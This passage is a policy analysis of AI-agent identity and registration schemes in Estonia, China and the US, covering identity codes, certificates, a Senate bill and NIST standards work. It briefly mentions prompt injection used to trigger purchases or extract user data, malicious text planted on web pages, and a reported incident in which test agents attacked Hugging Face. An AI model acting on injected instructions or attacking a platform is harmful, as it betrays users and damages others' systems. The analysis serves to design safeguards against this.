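The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of feedback, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared. It warned that the draft could be dangerous if adopted unchanged and advised the ministries not to approve it in that form.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told the public broadcaster ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both comparable to those of the ID card or its phone equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ansper warned that the code could lower overall security if the agent's security were weaker than that and users gave it broad authority.

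Estonians give their personal codes to employers and pharmacies without much worry, because logging in also takes the card or phone and a PIN. An agent code would need something equivalent, probably a secret key that only the agent can use. An ID card keeps its key in a chip, and the holder types a PIN each time. An agent that works overnight has to use its key with nobody present, so the key would likely be stored on a laptop or a company's server. An attacker who stole it could approach the tax office as the taxpayer's agent without having the taxpayer's card. The state would in effect have created a second, less secure way to reach the same records.

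How much harm a stolen key could do depends on Ansper's second condition, broad authority. If the agent in Tartu may only view income records, a thief with its key could read them. If it may also sign, the thief could commit the taxpayer to a loan. European Union rules on advanced electronic signatures require the signatory to have sole control over the means of signing, which is difficult to reconcile with software that decides for itself when to sign. For now, a view-only agent is the more plausible use of the code.

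Cybernetica's technology is part of Smart-ID, so the company has a commercial interest in strong authentication, but its argument is sound regardless of who would supply the product. A better reply to Ansper is that many people already let agents use their full login, and a moderately secure key with narrow permissions might be safer. This holds only if the limits from the June plan are in place and people stop sharing their logins once they have a code.

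Estonia's data protection regulator raised a different objection, about what an entry in the register could prove. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* mentions it alongside Cybernetica's. According to the published description, an entry would prove that a code belongs to the taxpayer, but not that the program presenting the code was the one the taxpayer had in mind, or that the taxpayer had agreed to what it did. Teige makes a similar point in asking who authorised the action.

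The gap would become obvious in a dispute. Suppose the agent submits a form claiming a deduction that the taxpayer isn't entitled to. The tax office can show that an agent with the taxpayer's code sent the form, but the taxpayer says the agent had permission only to view records. Without a reliable record of the permission, neither side can prove what the agent was allowed to do. A dishonest taxpayer could also tell the agent to claim the deduction and then blame the software. The register would narrow the dispute to one person and their agent, but settling it would require the permission record and the deployer's log.

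Vahtras has replied that the codes would not give agents their own identities, and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is a good answer to fears that Estonia was about to recognise software as a legal person. It is also quite a retreat from June, when the government announced digital identities for AI agents in a headline. His reply doesn't address Ansper's point, since a code that only marks an act as automated still needs protection against theft. The limit of one agent per person is a more substantial concession, because it reduces how much can go wrong while the government tests the system.

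Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR trick, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The critics have a point about the June announcement, which promised considerably more than the bill seems to deliver. The bill's core is modest but has some value. A log that separates a taxpayer's actions from their agent's would help with honest mistakes, and Estonia can create one more cheaply than a country without a national digital identity.

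### An extension of a person's identity

The bill extends a person's digital identity to software and does little to govern agents as a population. The code works rather like a second card on a bank account. The bank can see which card someone used, but one customer still answers for the account. Ilves similarly reads the plan as an extension of delegated authority in *Built for Delegation*. With one code per person, the register couldn't count agents. A taxpayer might replace one company's agent with another's, or run three copies at once, and the code could stay the same.

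Neither the June statement nor Daily Baltic's account of the draft mentions a penalty for an agent that misbehaves, or for a person who uses one without a code. The taxpayer would presumably answer for a false claim under ordinary tax law, as now. Cancelling an agent's code would be a weak sanction, because the agent could go back to using the taxpayer's login. Re-registering the agent would at least achieve little, because the new code would lead back to the same person. In Drake's registry, by contrast, an operator can get a clean record by buying new hardware.

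Neither account mentions duties for developers or deployers. The register would link a code to the principal, who is usually the party least able to inspect the model or explain what it did. If the taxpayer uses an agent hosted by a company, that company has the log, but the register as described wouldn't name the company. If a popular model misread a tax rule for thousands of people, nothing in the register would connect their cases. Adding the deployer and the model to each entry would fix this, but the state would also learn which AI product each person uses.

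## China's agent identity codes and filing rules

China's scheme starts with the companies that offer agents, whereas Estonia's starts with the people who use them, and China's is further along. At a meeting in Beijing in July 2026, organisers issued the first batch of more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The codes are voluntary so far, but the standards authority plans to make them compulsory. Separately, regulators are extending China's filing system from AI models to agents. Under this system, providers submit their AI services to the authorities for assessment and registration. The police don't appear to run either scheme.

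### Four documents and their legal force

The policy comes from "implementation opinions" that three central bodies issued jointly on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) names them as the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Implementation opinions tell officials what to work on but are not law, and these set no fines.

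Most of the 38 items promote agents, with suggested uses from crop advice to court paperwork. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full translation, describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The governance items are mostly instructions to explore or develop something. Officials are to explore registration platforms that manage agents' digital identities and record their developers, deployment and compliance certificates. They are also to work out which decisions only the user may make, which need the user's permission and which an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. Entertainment and office agents would mostly face self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms.

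The identity codes come from GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven technical documents that the standards authority presented on 26 June. Cao reports that the stated aim is a single identity framework for all AI agents. The "GB/Z" prefix marks the documents as guidance, so companies can ignore them for now. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European industry, the authority intends to make the identity code standards mandatory after pilot users have tested them. Foreign companies might then need Chinese codes to offer agents in China.

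The industry ministry's notice of 6 November has more immediate force, because it builds on an existing licensing system for telecoms equipment. It covers phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the ministry wants risk assessments and better testing before such devices connect to the network. Before upgrading an agent over the internet, a manufacturer must prepare a plan, have experts assess it and seek comments.

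The ministry will also push app developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps. This addresses commercial conflicts like the one in December 2025, when WeChat and other apps restricted a ByteDance phone assistant that worked by reading the screen and pressing buttons for the user. With declarations, phone makers would know which apps their agents may use, but a dominant app could also shut out competing assistants.

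The fourth document is the national informatisation plan for 2026 to 2030, issued by the Communist Party's central cyberspace commission. Zhao Jingwu's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) quotes its call to improve assessment and filing for agents, for on-device models and for services that imitate human interaction. Plans of this kind direct government agencies, so companies will not know what they must file until regulators write the detailed rules.

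### What an identity code contains

According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), identity registration service providers allocate the codes. Each code belongs to one agent and is hierarchical, so different parts can identify different things.

A closely related design gives an idea of what those parts might be. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*, describe a system with almost the same architecture as the national standards. Their code may contain:

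- the registration centre that issued it
- the company that provides the agent
- a serial number for the agent and one for the instance
- a check code, which helps to catch errors.

The instance number would matter a great deal. Suppose a travel company in Hangzhou runs ten thousand copies of its booking agent. A hotel would need instance numbers to tell which copy made a fraudulent booking; otherwise it would learn only that one of the company's agents did. The ministry's rule of one code per agent leaves open whether each copy counts as a separate agent, and so whether each would get its own code.

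China is also giving humanoid robots identity codes. CGTN (2026) reports that each robot will get a 29-digit number intended to make it traceable. Copying is hardly a problem for these codes, because nobody can copy a robot like a file.

### How one agent verifies another

The ministry's explanation and the draft by Liu and colleagues are consistent enough that we can use them to trace a booking through the system. Suppose the Hangzhou company's agent wants to book a room from a hotel's agent.

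1. Each company applies to a registration service provider, which verifies its agent.
2. The registration provider creates an account for the agent, allocates a code and issues a credential, such as a digital certificate.
3. The hotel publishes a description of what its agent can do, linked to the agent's code. The travel agent searches these descriptions and finds it.
4. Before they discuss the room, each agent checks the other's credential. It confirms that the credential is genuine and in date, and that nobody has suspended or revoked it. A separate verification service can do this check.
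5. The hotel's agent decides which functions to open to the travel agent, such as viewing prices or making a booking.
6. If something goes wrong later, the registration provider can suspend the travel agent's identity, restore it or revoke it for good.

Two-way checks are useful because the traveller also needs protection from a fake hotel. But the process identifies the company whose agent is asking, not whether the traveller wanted the room. The May opinions require agents to stay within the user's authorisation, so a complete system would also need a reliable record of that permission. Estonia's code has a similar gap, although it does identify the person whose permission is needed.

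### CNNIC certificates through Alibaba Cloud

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain and comes under the Cyberspace Administration, already issues identity certificates for agents. Alibaba Cloud handles the applications, and its instructions, *My agents*, show how this works for an agent at an address such as agent.example.com.

1. The company or person registering the agent passes an identity check. Nobody can register an agent without an approved registrant.
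2. The registrant enters the agent's name, internet address, version number, connection details and a description of up to 150 characters. The system combines the version and address into a unique name, such as ati://v1.0.0.agent.example.com.
3. The registrant proves control of the address by adding a short text record to its entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book.
4. The registrant creates a pair of cryptographic keys on its own computer. It keeps the private key and sends the public one with a certificate request, which includes the registrant's name.
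5. CNNIC reviews the application, issues the certificate and enters it in a transparency log, a record that makes it harder to issue or change certificates unnoticed.
6. The registrant publishes further DNS records, which let other agents find this one and check that its certificate matches. Once Alibaba Cloud has verified them and CNNIC has completed the log entry, the agent becomes active.

This is a sensible reuse of a system that already works for websites. Control of an internet address is easy to test, and the private key never leaves the registrant. CNNIC also carries out its own review, so it doesn't depend on Alibaba Cloud alone.

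An agent's trust level is basic, enhanced or advanced, depending on how many DNS records its registrant publishes. Advanced status requires all four, including two that tie the agent's certificates to its address. This makes impersonation harder, but no level requires a test of how the agent behaves.

The registrant chooses the version number, so an operator could switch to a different model without changing it. Several copies of an agent could also share one private key, which, under the instructions, the registrant creates with ordinary software. The certificate therefore identifies the organisation behind an address much more reliably than it identifies a particular piece of software.

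Revocation is permanent. CNNIC's certificate becomes invalid, the agent's DNS records disappear, and the registrant can't reactivate the entry. A registrant with another address could apply again, so revocation would keep them out only if CNNIC kept a record of who was behind the first agent and refused the second application. The identity check makes that possible, but the published steps don't include a ban on reapplying.

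CNNIC's names seem to be separate from the codes in the national standards. In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, began a trial of a third system, its own identity network. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026) reports that the network offers registration, identity checks and agent lookup through centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere. One agent could therefore have three identifiers from three bodies. If a registration provider revoked one, the others might still work unless the bodies shared their records.

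### What the police do

China has no publicly known police register of AI agents. The Ministry of Public Security, which heads the national police, was not one of the three bodies behind the May opinions. Neither the opinions nor the industry ministry's explanation of the standards gives local police a role in issuing codes. The police could keep an internal list without announcing it, but these documents contain no instruction for operators to report agents to a police station.

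The police do supervise many of the computer systems on which agents run. Under China's graded protection scheme, operators classify their systems by the damage a failure could cause, and file all but the lowest grade with the police. Website operators must also file with the local police. The police therefore probably already have the Hangzhou travel company on record as the operator of a website and a computer system, and its booking agent wouldn't need a separate entry.

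Chinese law also requires network operators to help the police and state security services with criminal investigations and national security work, so investigators can demand information from companies. If a fraudster used the travel agent, investigators could find out from the registration provider who held the agent's code, then ask the travel company for its logs. They would get much of the benefit of a register without maintaining one.

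Police may also use agents. The May opinions encourage agents that recognise abnormal behaviour and warn of threats to public safety. They call for mandatory standards for public security uses.

### The online identity service for people

The Ministry of Public Security has a much larger role in identifying people online. Together with the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies, it issued rules, effective July 2025, for a voluntary national online identity service. A person who signs up gets a "network number" made up of letters and digits, and a matching digital certificate. They can use these to prove their identity to a website without giving it their name and identity card number.

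Its supporters point out that websites then hold less personal data, so a leak does less harm. This is a real benefit in China, where many online services must verify their users' identities. But a state service can then see information that used to be spread across many companies. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the draft rules in 2024 to fitting a monitor to everyone's online activity.

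No published rule links this service to agents. CNNIC checks whoever registers an agent, which will often be a company, and Alibaba Cloud's instructions don't mention network numbers. As the industry ministry explains them, the national standards identify agents but don't require the identity of each user.

A link would be easy to create, though. If a traveller logged in to the booking agent with a network number, the company's records would connect that number to everything the agent did for the traveller. The authorities could use this link without putting the number in the agent's public code. It would partly solve the problem of proving whom an agent acted for, but users would lose considerable privacy.

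### Duties and penalties

Agents have no legal duties in this system. The standards describe what an agent's software should do, but any legal penalty falls on a company or person, whose duties depend on their role.

| Party | Main duties | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Assess and file public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Orders to correct problems, suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
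| Deployer | Keep the agent within the user's authorisation; in sensitive sectors, file and test it as regulators require | Product recall; fines if it breaks existing law |
| Device maker | Assess the risks of built-in agents and pass network-access testing | Refusal of a licence; fines for selling unlicensed equipment |
| App developer | Declare whether agents may operate the app | None announced |
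| User | No duty to register | Ordinary liability for fraud or other misuse |

The model provider's filing duty already applies under 2023 rules on generative AI. Many of the duties listed for deployers are still policy rather than binding rules, because regulators have not yet decided which agents count as sensitive or what companies must submit.

The larger fines come from general laws. Since 1 January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for breaches with especially serious consequences. Serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. These laws would apply to a travel company that leaked customers' passport details, whether or not its agent had a code. According to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's 2026 legislative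 plan called for faster work on AI laws, so more specific penalties may follow.

The May opinions add a softer sanction. Industry organisations are to set up voluntary credit ratings for companies that develop, distribute or provide agents, and to discipline those that abuse the technology, advertise falsely or hide defects. A company with a poor rating could lose business if large platforms used the ratings. But companies with something to hide have little reason to join a voluntary scheme, so the ratings will probably work best on those that already behave fairly well.

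Suspending an agent's identity would be quicker than suing its operator, but the industry ministry's explanation doesn't specify grounds for suspension or a route of appeal. This matters little while the codes are voluntary. If they become compulsory, a registration provider could stop a company's agent from operating, and the company would need a way to challenge that decision.

### How filing and identity codes could work together

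Filing lets a regulator examine a service, ideally before people rely on it, while an identity code lets others recognise an agent while it is running. An agent may have one without the other.

Filing the model alone isn't enough for agents. The Hangzhou company might build its booking agent on a model that another company filed as a chatbot, then give the agent access to payment cards, which creates risks the original assessment didn't cover. A separate filing for the agent would let regulators examine the payment tools and the limits on their use. Filing every small change would be impractical, so regulators will have to decide which changes require a new assessment.

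Codes could make those filings more useful. A hotel could look up the travel agent's code to see whether the agent had passed an assessment. If regulators ordered a recall, registration providers could suspend the affected agents' codes, and other agents would then refuse to deal with them. This would work only where services require valid codes.

The planned registration platforms could hold the necessary information, since the May opinions mention developer details and compliance certificates. No published rule yet makes filing a condition for getting a code, and the CNNIC application form has no field for the underlying model or a filing number. Adding both fields would be a simple improvement. If agents from fifty companies all began to ignore spending limits, investigators could then see that they used the same model and take the problem to its developer.

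China is better placed than Estonia to make this connection because it already requires many model providers to file. The codes could help officials oversee those providers by showing where a faulty model is in use. They could also weaken that oversight if officials found it easier to suspend individual agents than to confront a large developer.

### How Zhao would divide the duties

Zhao, an associate professor of law at Beihang University, argues that developers and service providers should no longer carry almost all of the responsibility. They have traditionally carried it because they have the most control. With agents, a user can grant excessive permissions, a third party can plant malicious text on a web page, and some users remove the provider's safety restrictions. Several of these causes may contribute to the same harm.

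Zhao would therefore divide cybersecurity duties among developers, providers, deployers and users according to how much control each had over the risk in each case. A company couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that its technology is neutral or that better protection wasn't yet possible. In the hotel example, the developer might be responsible for a model that routinely ignores spending limits, the travel company for connecting it to a payment card without a cap, and the traveller for deliberately disabling a cap.

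This is fairer than making one party pay for everything, but it is harder to apply because control often overlaps and a company can design a product so that users appear to have chosen the risk. A traveller who presses "allow all" may not know that the agent can now read every message on the phone. Zhao recognises that many users don't understand such permissions, and wants companies to explain in simple terms what each one is for and what could go wrong.

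Even a clear explanation won't help much if people see one every few minutes, so users' duties should probably stay narrow. It makes sense to hold users responsible for deliberately removing a safeguard, but blaming them for accepting a default setting would be too lenient on the company that chose it.

Zhao also proposes that companies keep logs and audit agents' behaviour, because otherwise nobody could prove which party caused the harm. The proposal depends heavily on these records, since a court dividing blame among four parties needs to know what the user allowed, what the agent read and how the model responded. A rule that placed all liability on the deployer would need far less evidence, and so less monitoring of users.

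### Surveillance

The codes reveal fairly little about ordinary users. A CNNIC certificate names the registrant, so a hotel dealing with a travel company's agent would see the company's name and not the traveller's. This protects customers of large services quite well, but someone who registers a personal agent under their own name has less protection, because every service that checks the certificate could recognise them.

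A greater risk is that a code used across services makes it easier to combine the records each service keeps, a concern Chan and colleagues raised about agent IDs in general. An investigator could use the code to match the travel company's logs with the hotel's without a central database.

Verification could also create a record of which agents are in contact and when, if agents ask a central service whether a credential is still valid. A downloaded list of revoked credentials would reveal less, because each agent could check it privately. Liu and colleagues allow an independent third party to run the verification service and recommend privacy controls for agents' monitoring data, but they leave most security questions to other proposals.

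The May opinions would go further in important uses, calling for officials to explore blockchain and similar technology to make agents' behaviour traceable. A permanent record might help a patient prove that a medical agent gave harmful advice. It could also keep sensitive details long after anyone needed them, unless it held only proof that a log existed and the log itself could be deleted.

Chan and his co-authors wanted an independent adjudicator to approve requests to identify the person behind an agent. That safeguard is largely missing in China, where police generally don't need a judge's approval to demand records from a company. Keeping the codes out of police hands therefore offers less protection than it might elsewhere. Lao's objection to the identity service for people would apply more strongly if the government linked that service to agents, because an agent's log can include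 what a person asked for and why, as well as which sites they visited.

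## United States proposals for an agent registry and government credentials

In China, app developers can still decide whether agents may operate their apps. A US Senate bill would take much of that choice away from the largest online platforms if the agent's provider has registered with the federal government. US intelligence agencies also want identities for the agents they run themselves. Both efforts could draw on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has only begun to address how to identify agents.

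### The AI AGENT Act so far

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows its referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the bill as pending there and expected it to change in committee. As the firm describes it, the introduced bill has the same main parts as the June draft, though smaller provisions may differ.

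Warner's ACCESS Act of 2019 would have made large social networks let users move their data to competitors. Congress never adopted it, as the Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman recounts in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). The new bill applies the same idea to agents, so a customer of a big online shop could send their own agent to buy things there instead of using the shop's assistant.

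### Who would register

The discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers "custodial user agents". These are agents that a user has expressly authorised, within documented limits, to deal with a large online platform. The user can withdraw this permission. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Online shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services can qualify.

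Senator Mark Warner's office promises a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents" in its one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), but the draft would require providers to register, rather than individual agents. The travel start-up in the flight example would register once for all ten thousand of its instances. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so a traveller with an agent on a home laptop would have to register before the agent could use a large platform's interface.

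The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would run the system. Under the draft it would work like this:

1. The provider registers with the FTC, possibly by simply attesting that it follows the rules.
2. A user authorises one of the provider's agents. The platform must be able to verify the authorisation, and the user must have an easy way to revoke it.
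3. The agent enters through an interface that the platform maintains for agents, and can do what the user could do there.
4. Within 180 days of the registration, the FTC or an approved certification body evaluates it.
5. If the provider or its agent breaks the rules, the FTC can remove the provider from the register.

The draft seems to let an agent start work at step 3, before anyone has evaluated its provider. A dishonest provider could do a lot of damage in six months with access to people's shopping accounts. The FTC could close this gap in its detailed rules, but then honest start-ups might wait half a year to enter the market.

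Certification bodies are meant to speed things up. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. No certifier could be owned by a single agent provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. But it could still get its revenue from fees charged to the companies it assesses, which gives it a reason to be lenient. TRUSTe's privacy seals, which Chan and colleagues cite as a warning, show how poorly certification can work.

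Accounts of the draft differ on how much the register would record about users. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, lists tracking designations among the register's functions, and CyberScoop reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The draft requires verifiable authorisation but doesn't expressly call for a central list of users. This matters for privacy because a federal list of who uses which agent would reveal much more about users than a list of companies would.

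### The duty to the user

A registered agent would owe its user a duty of loyalty similar to the one a lawyer owes a client. It would have to protect the user's data and follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations. It couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense or cause the user foreseeable harm. Selling the data or using it for advertising or profiling would be illegal. Users couldn't waive any of these protections by accepting the terms of service.

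The draft would also require the user's express and specific permission before an agent could transfer its authority to another company's agent, which would then have the same duties. This is a sensible legal rule, but it would be hard to enforce once a job has passed through several agents.

Oddly, the draft places these duties on the agent itself, which can't pay a fine. Another clause requires the provider to take reasonable measures to keep its agents compliant and attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. It is less clear how the law would treat one serious violation. The FTC could apparently deregister the provider for it, but the attribution clause mentions only patterns.

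Goodman doubts that anyone can verify an agent's loyalty. An agent often has to guess what its user wants, and an honest mistake can look like favouritism. If an agent books a hotel that pays its provider a commission, the commission may have influenced its choice, or it may have judged that the user would like the location. Goodman adds that agents can't yet reliably explain their actions.

The draft's record-keeping duty is easier to meet than this suggests, because it covers an agent's actions and doesn't mention its reasons. A log of actions would show that the agent compared only hotels that pay commission, which is useful evidence even without an explanation, although a single suspicious booking would still be hard to judge.

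The draft also does not settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that produces a much more expensive booking than the user expected. If the agent was authenticated but exceeded its permission, the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider could bear the loss. The draft would only set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, which leaves a significant gap in a law meant to make agents accountable.

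### Why the register is mainly an entry ticket

Registration would give an agent a new right of access to platforms. Platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms and offer them an interface equivalent to the one the platforms' own assistants use. They could charge for excessive traffic, such as an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could also appeal to the FTC.

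The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), also from Senator Mark Warner's office, explains that only registered agents would get these rights because platforms would otherwise have to admit every program that claimed to represent a user. It gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that harvested Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

The register would contain much less than a police record needs. Under the draft, providers keep their agents' logs and don't have to send them to the government. Users can access the logs and have them deleted. An agent that never visits a large platform doesn't need to be registered. Investigators could learn from the register that a company offers agents, but would have to get everything else from the company.

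This design gives honest start-ups a strong reason to register, because a platform with its own shopping assistant may otherwise shut them out. Estonia's agent code offers much less in return, since people can already let an agent use their login. But US registration is of no use to some providers. It gives them no right to enter smaller sites, and a provider that depends on behavioural advertising would have to change its business before it could use the registration. The section-by-section document suggests user fees, advertising that doesn't use personal data and perhaps affiliate links as alternatives.

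Fraudsters have the least reason to register. They can have an agent operate a browser with a customer's login, which Davis Wright Tremaine points out the bill doesn't address. Platforms may refuse unregistered agents but don't have to, and CyberScoop reports that the FTC couldn't bar platforms from dealing with providers that fail to meet the standards. A provider would break the law by using the official interface without registering, but the FTC might never learn of one that avoided the interface.

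The register would probably improve conduct most among companies that already want to be legitimate. For them, the penalties are substantial. The FTC could treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. A deregistered company would also lose its guaranteed access. The draft doesn't say whether the same people could then register a new company, and self-attestation would make that easy unless the FTC checked who was behind each application.

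### A separate register for models

The agent register would name the start-up but not necessarily the developer of the model its agents use. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, summarises his separate bill for developers, the Secure AI Development Act. The bill would require the most advanced models to undergo tests led by the National Security Agency before deployment. It would also create a public register of those models and a public database of safety incidents that companies could report voluntarily.

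This division makes sense, since a faulty model and a dishonest travel company need different remedies. Linking the two registers would make them more useful. If agents from fifty providers all began to ignore spending limits, the FTC could look up which model they shared and alert the officials responsible for testing it. Neither the draft's registration rules nor the summary of the developer bill provides for such a link.

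Warner introduced the agent bill on the day OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the incident shows that FTC registration is relevant. The incident seems to be a better argument for the developer bill, because OpenAI's agents weren't serving consumers and didn't enter through an interface where anyone would have checked their registration.

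### Zero trust and the intelligence agencies

The talk of "birth certificates" for agents comes from a conference in Tampa on 10 August 2026, where Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, discussed the security of government networks. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) covered the event.

Under an approach called zero trust, a network checks who is requesting data, from which device and with what permission, wherever the request comes from. Older networks checked users when they connected and largely trusted them after that. Zero trust also gives users only the access their job requires, so a stolen password opens only a few files.

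The principle of minimal access is hard to apply to agents. An analyst who asks an agent to trace a ship can't say in advance which databases it will need, and the easy solution is to give it access to all of them. According to PYMNTS, Cossa said AI had "completely spun Zero Trust on its head" because agencies were moving from minimal access to giving an agent everything it needs to work independently. Cossa proposes starting with a common identity system.

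Suppose the analyst's agent needs satellite images from a second agency. If it uses the analyst's login, the second agency sees only the analyst and can't give the agent narrower access than the analyst has. If the agent has an ID that only the analyst's agency recognises, the second agency can't verify it and might not find out if the agent has been shut down. A shared system would let the second agency check which agent is making the request, whom it works for and whether its permission is still valid.

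Cossa said the government doesn't yet have such a system across its agencies. The intelligence community's identity service was due to begin pilots in working environments in autumn 2026. Agencies are therefore adopting agents before they have a common way to recognise each other's agents.

"Birth certificate" is a slightly misleading name for the credential agents need, which would work more like a staff badge. An employer issues a badge for a particular job and can cancel it, whereas a birth certificate lasts for life and doesn't grant access to anything.

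Even a perfect credential would leave some authorization problems unsolved. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, an analyst might be cleared to read each of fifty documents but not to know what they reveal together. An agent could pass the access check for every document and make the connection in a minute, while a human might take weeks.

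### How far NIST has got

NIST launched a broader programme on agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes the initiative's aims as making agents from different makers work together and addressing their identity and security. The concept paper, published the same month, belongs to a separate project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples from commercial products.

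Booth and colleagues want to reuse existing standards where possible, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. OAuth lets a program receive a limited token instead of a password, so an office agent could get a token that lets it read a calendar for an hour but not send email. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. SCIM helps organisations create and delete accounts across many systems at once, so they could use it to shut an agent out of all those systems.

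The paper leaves open the harder questions of whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how to limit permissions when nobody can predict what the agent will need, and how to link its actions to a person's approval.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. Companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security mostly favoured giving agents their own identities. According to Technology Policy Institute (2026), they asked for unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation "at machine speed", and generally agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies, such as Okta, sell identity products, but their advice is fairly standard security practice.

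*Back to the Future*, a blog post by NIST staff on the comments, reports that in the meantime many people give an agent their password, while others give it a long-lived token that works for anyone who holds it. A safer kind of token works only with a secret key, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it. The post also warns against asking people to approve every step, because they soon start clicking "allow" without reading.

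These warnings are useful, but NIST has not yet produced the detailed practice guide the project is meant to deliver. The advance listing for Galluzzo's conference session on 10 November still described the demonstration as planned. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". It includes a summary of the comments, an online resource hub and an invitation to submit further comments on a rolling basis.

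### Public agents and government agents

| | AI AGENT Act | Intelligence agencies' identity service |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those acting for consumers on large platforms | Those the agencies run on their own systems |
| Who answers for the agent | A private provider | A government agency |
| Main purpose | Open platforms to competing agents and protect their users | Control which agents can reach which data |
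| Agents without an ID | Platforms may refuse them | The network can refuse them |
| Stage reached | Senate bill, referred to committee | Pilots planned for autumn 2026 |

The intelligence agencies have an easier task than online shops because they control the networks, know their employees and can insist that every agent carries a credential. An online shop has no control over the software on a customer's laptop. NIST's staff acknowledge that businesses may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from the consumer when the two share a login.

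For that reason, Booth and colleagues limit their project to agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. Warner's bill depends on standards for those outside agents. The June draft would give NIST 180 days to find or write standards for verifying their identities, registration and permissions, and for revoking those permissions in real time. The deadline looks unrealistic because NIST has already spent longer than that on the simpler problem of agents inside organisations without completing its guide.

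The duty of loyalty in Warner's bill is meant to protect an agent's user, while Cossa's system, as reported, protects the government's data. The public also has an interest in government agents, because one agent could search many people's records very quickly. An ID would help an inspector identify which agent made a search and who sent that agent, but only if the agencies kept the logs and let the inspector see them.

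### Objections from companies and critics

Platforms could reasonably object that the bill would force them to create a new access route that attackers could use. Davis Wright Tremaine raises this problem, along with the risk that dishonest sellers will use prompt injection to trigger purchases or extract users' data. The draft lets platforms set security standards and block an agent while its provider fixes a fault. Separate access for agents may also be safer than the present situation, where platforms can't always tell when an agent is using a customer's password. But registration wouldn't prevent prompt injection, because an attacker can manipulate an honest company's agent.

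Another objection is that rules will be outdated before they take effect. In comments to NIST published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an industry coalition warned that static frameworks would have difficulty keeping up with agents and asked for guidance that NIST revises often. Warner's draft partly addresses this concern by leaving technical details to NIST and the FTC, but start-ups would then have to build products before they knew the final rules.

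The main civil-liberties worry is political control of the register. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions, and argues that the bill may be designed for a more independent FTC than now exists. She thinks the bill's focus on commerce avoids the most serious free speech problems. However, it also covers social networks and lets agents manage what users post there. An administration could pressure the FTC to deregister a company whose agents help people organise protests, and the company would then lose its right of access to every large platform.

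The draft offers some protection, because it ties deregistration to specific violations and because certification would give a company evidence in its favour. But the FTC would also choose the certifiers and write the deregistration procedure. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring published reasons and a quick court appeal before a deregistration takes effect, except for agents causing immediate harm.

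## Know-your-agent checks in payments and public services

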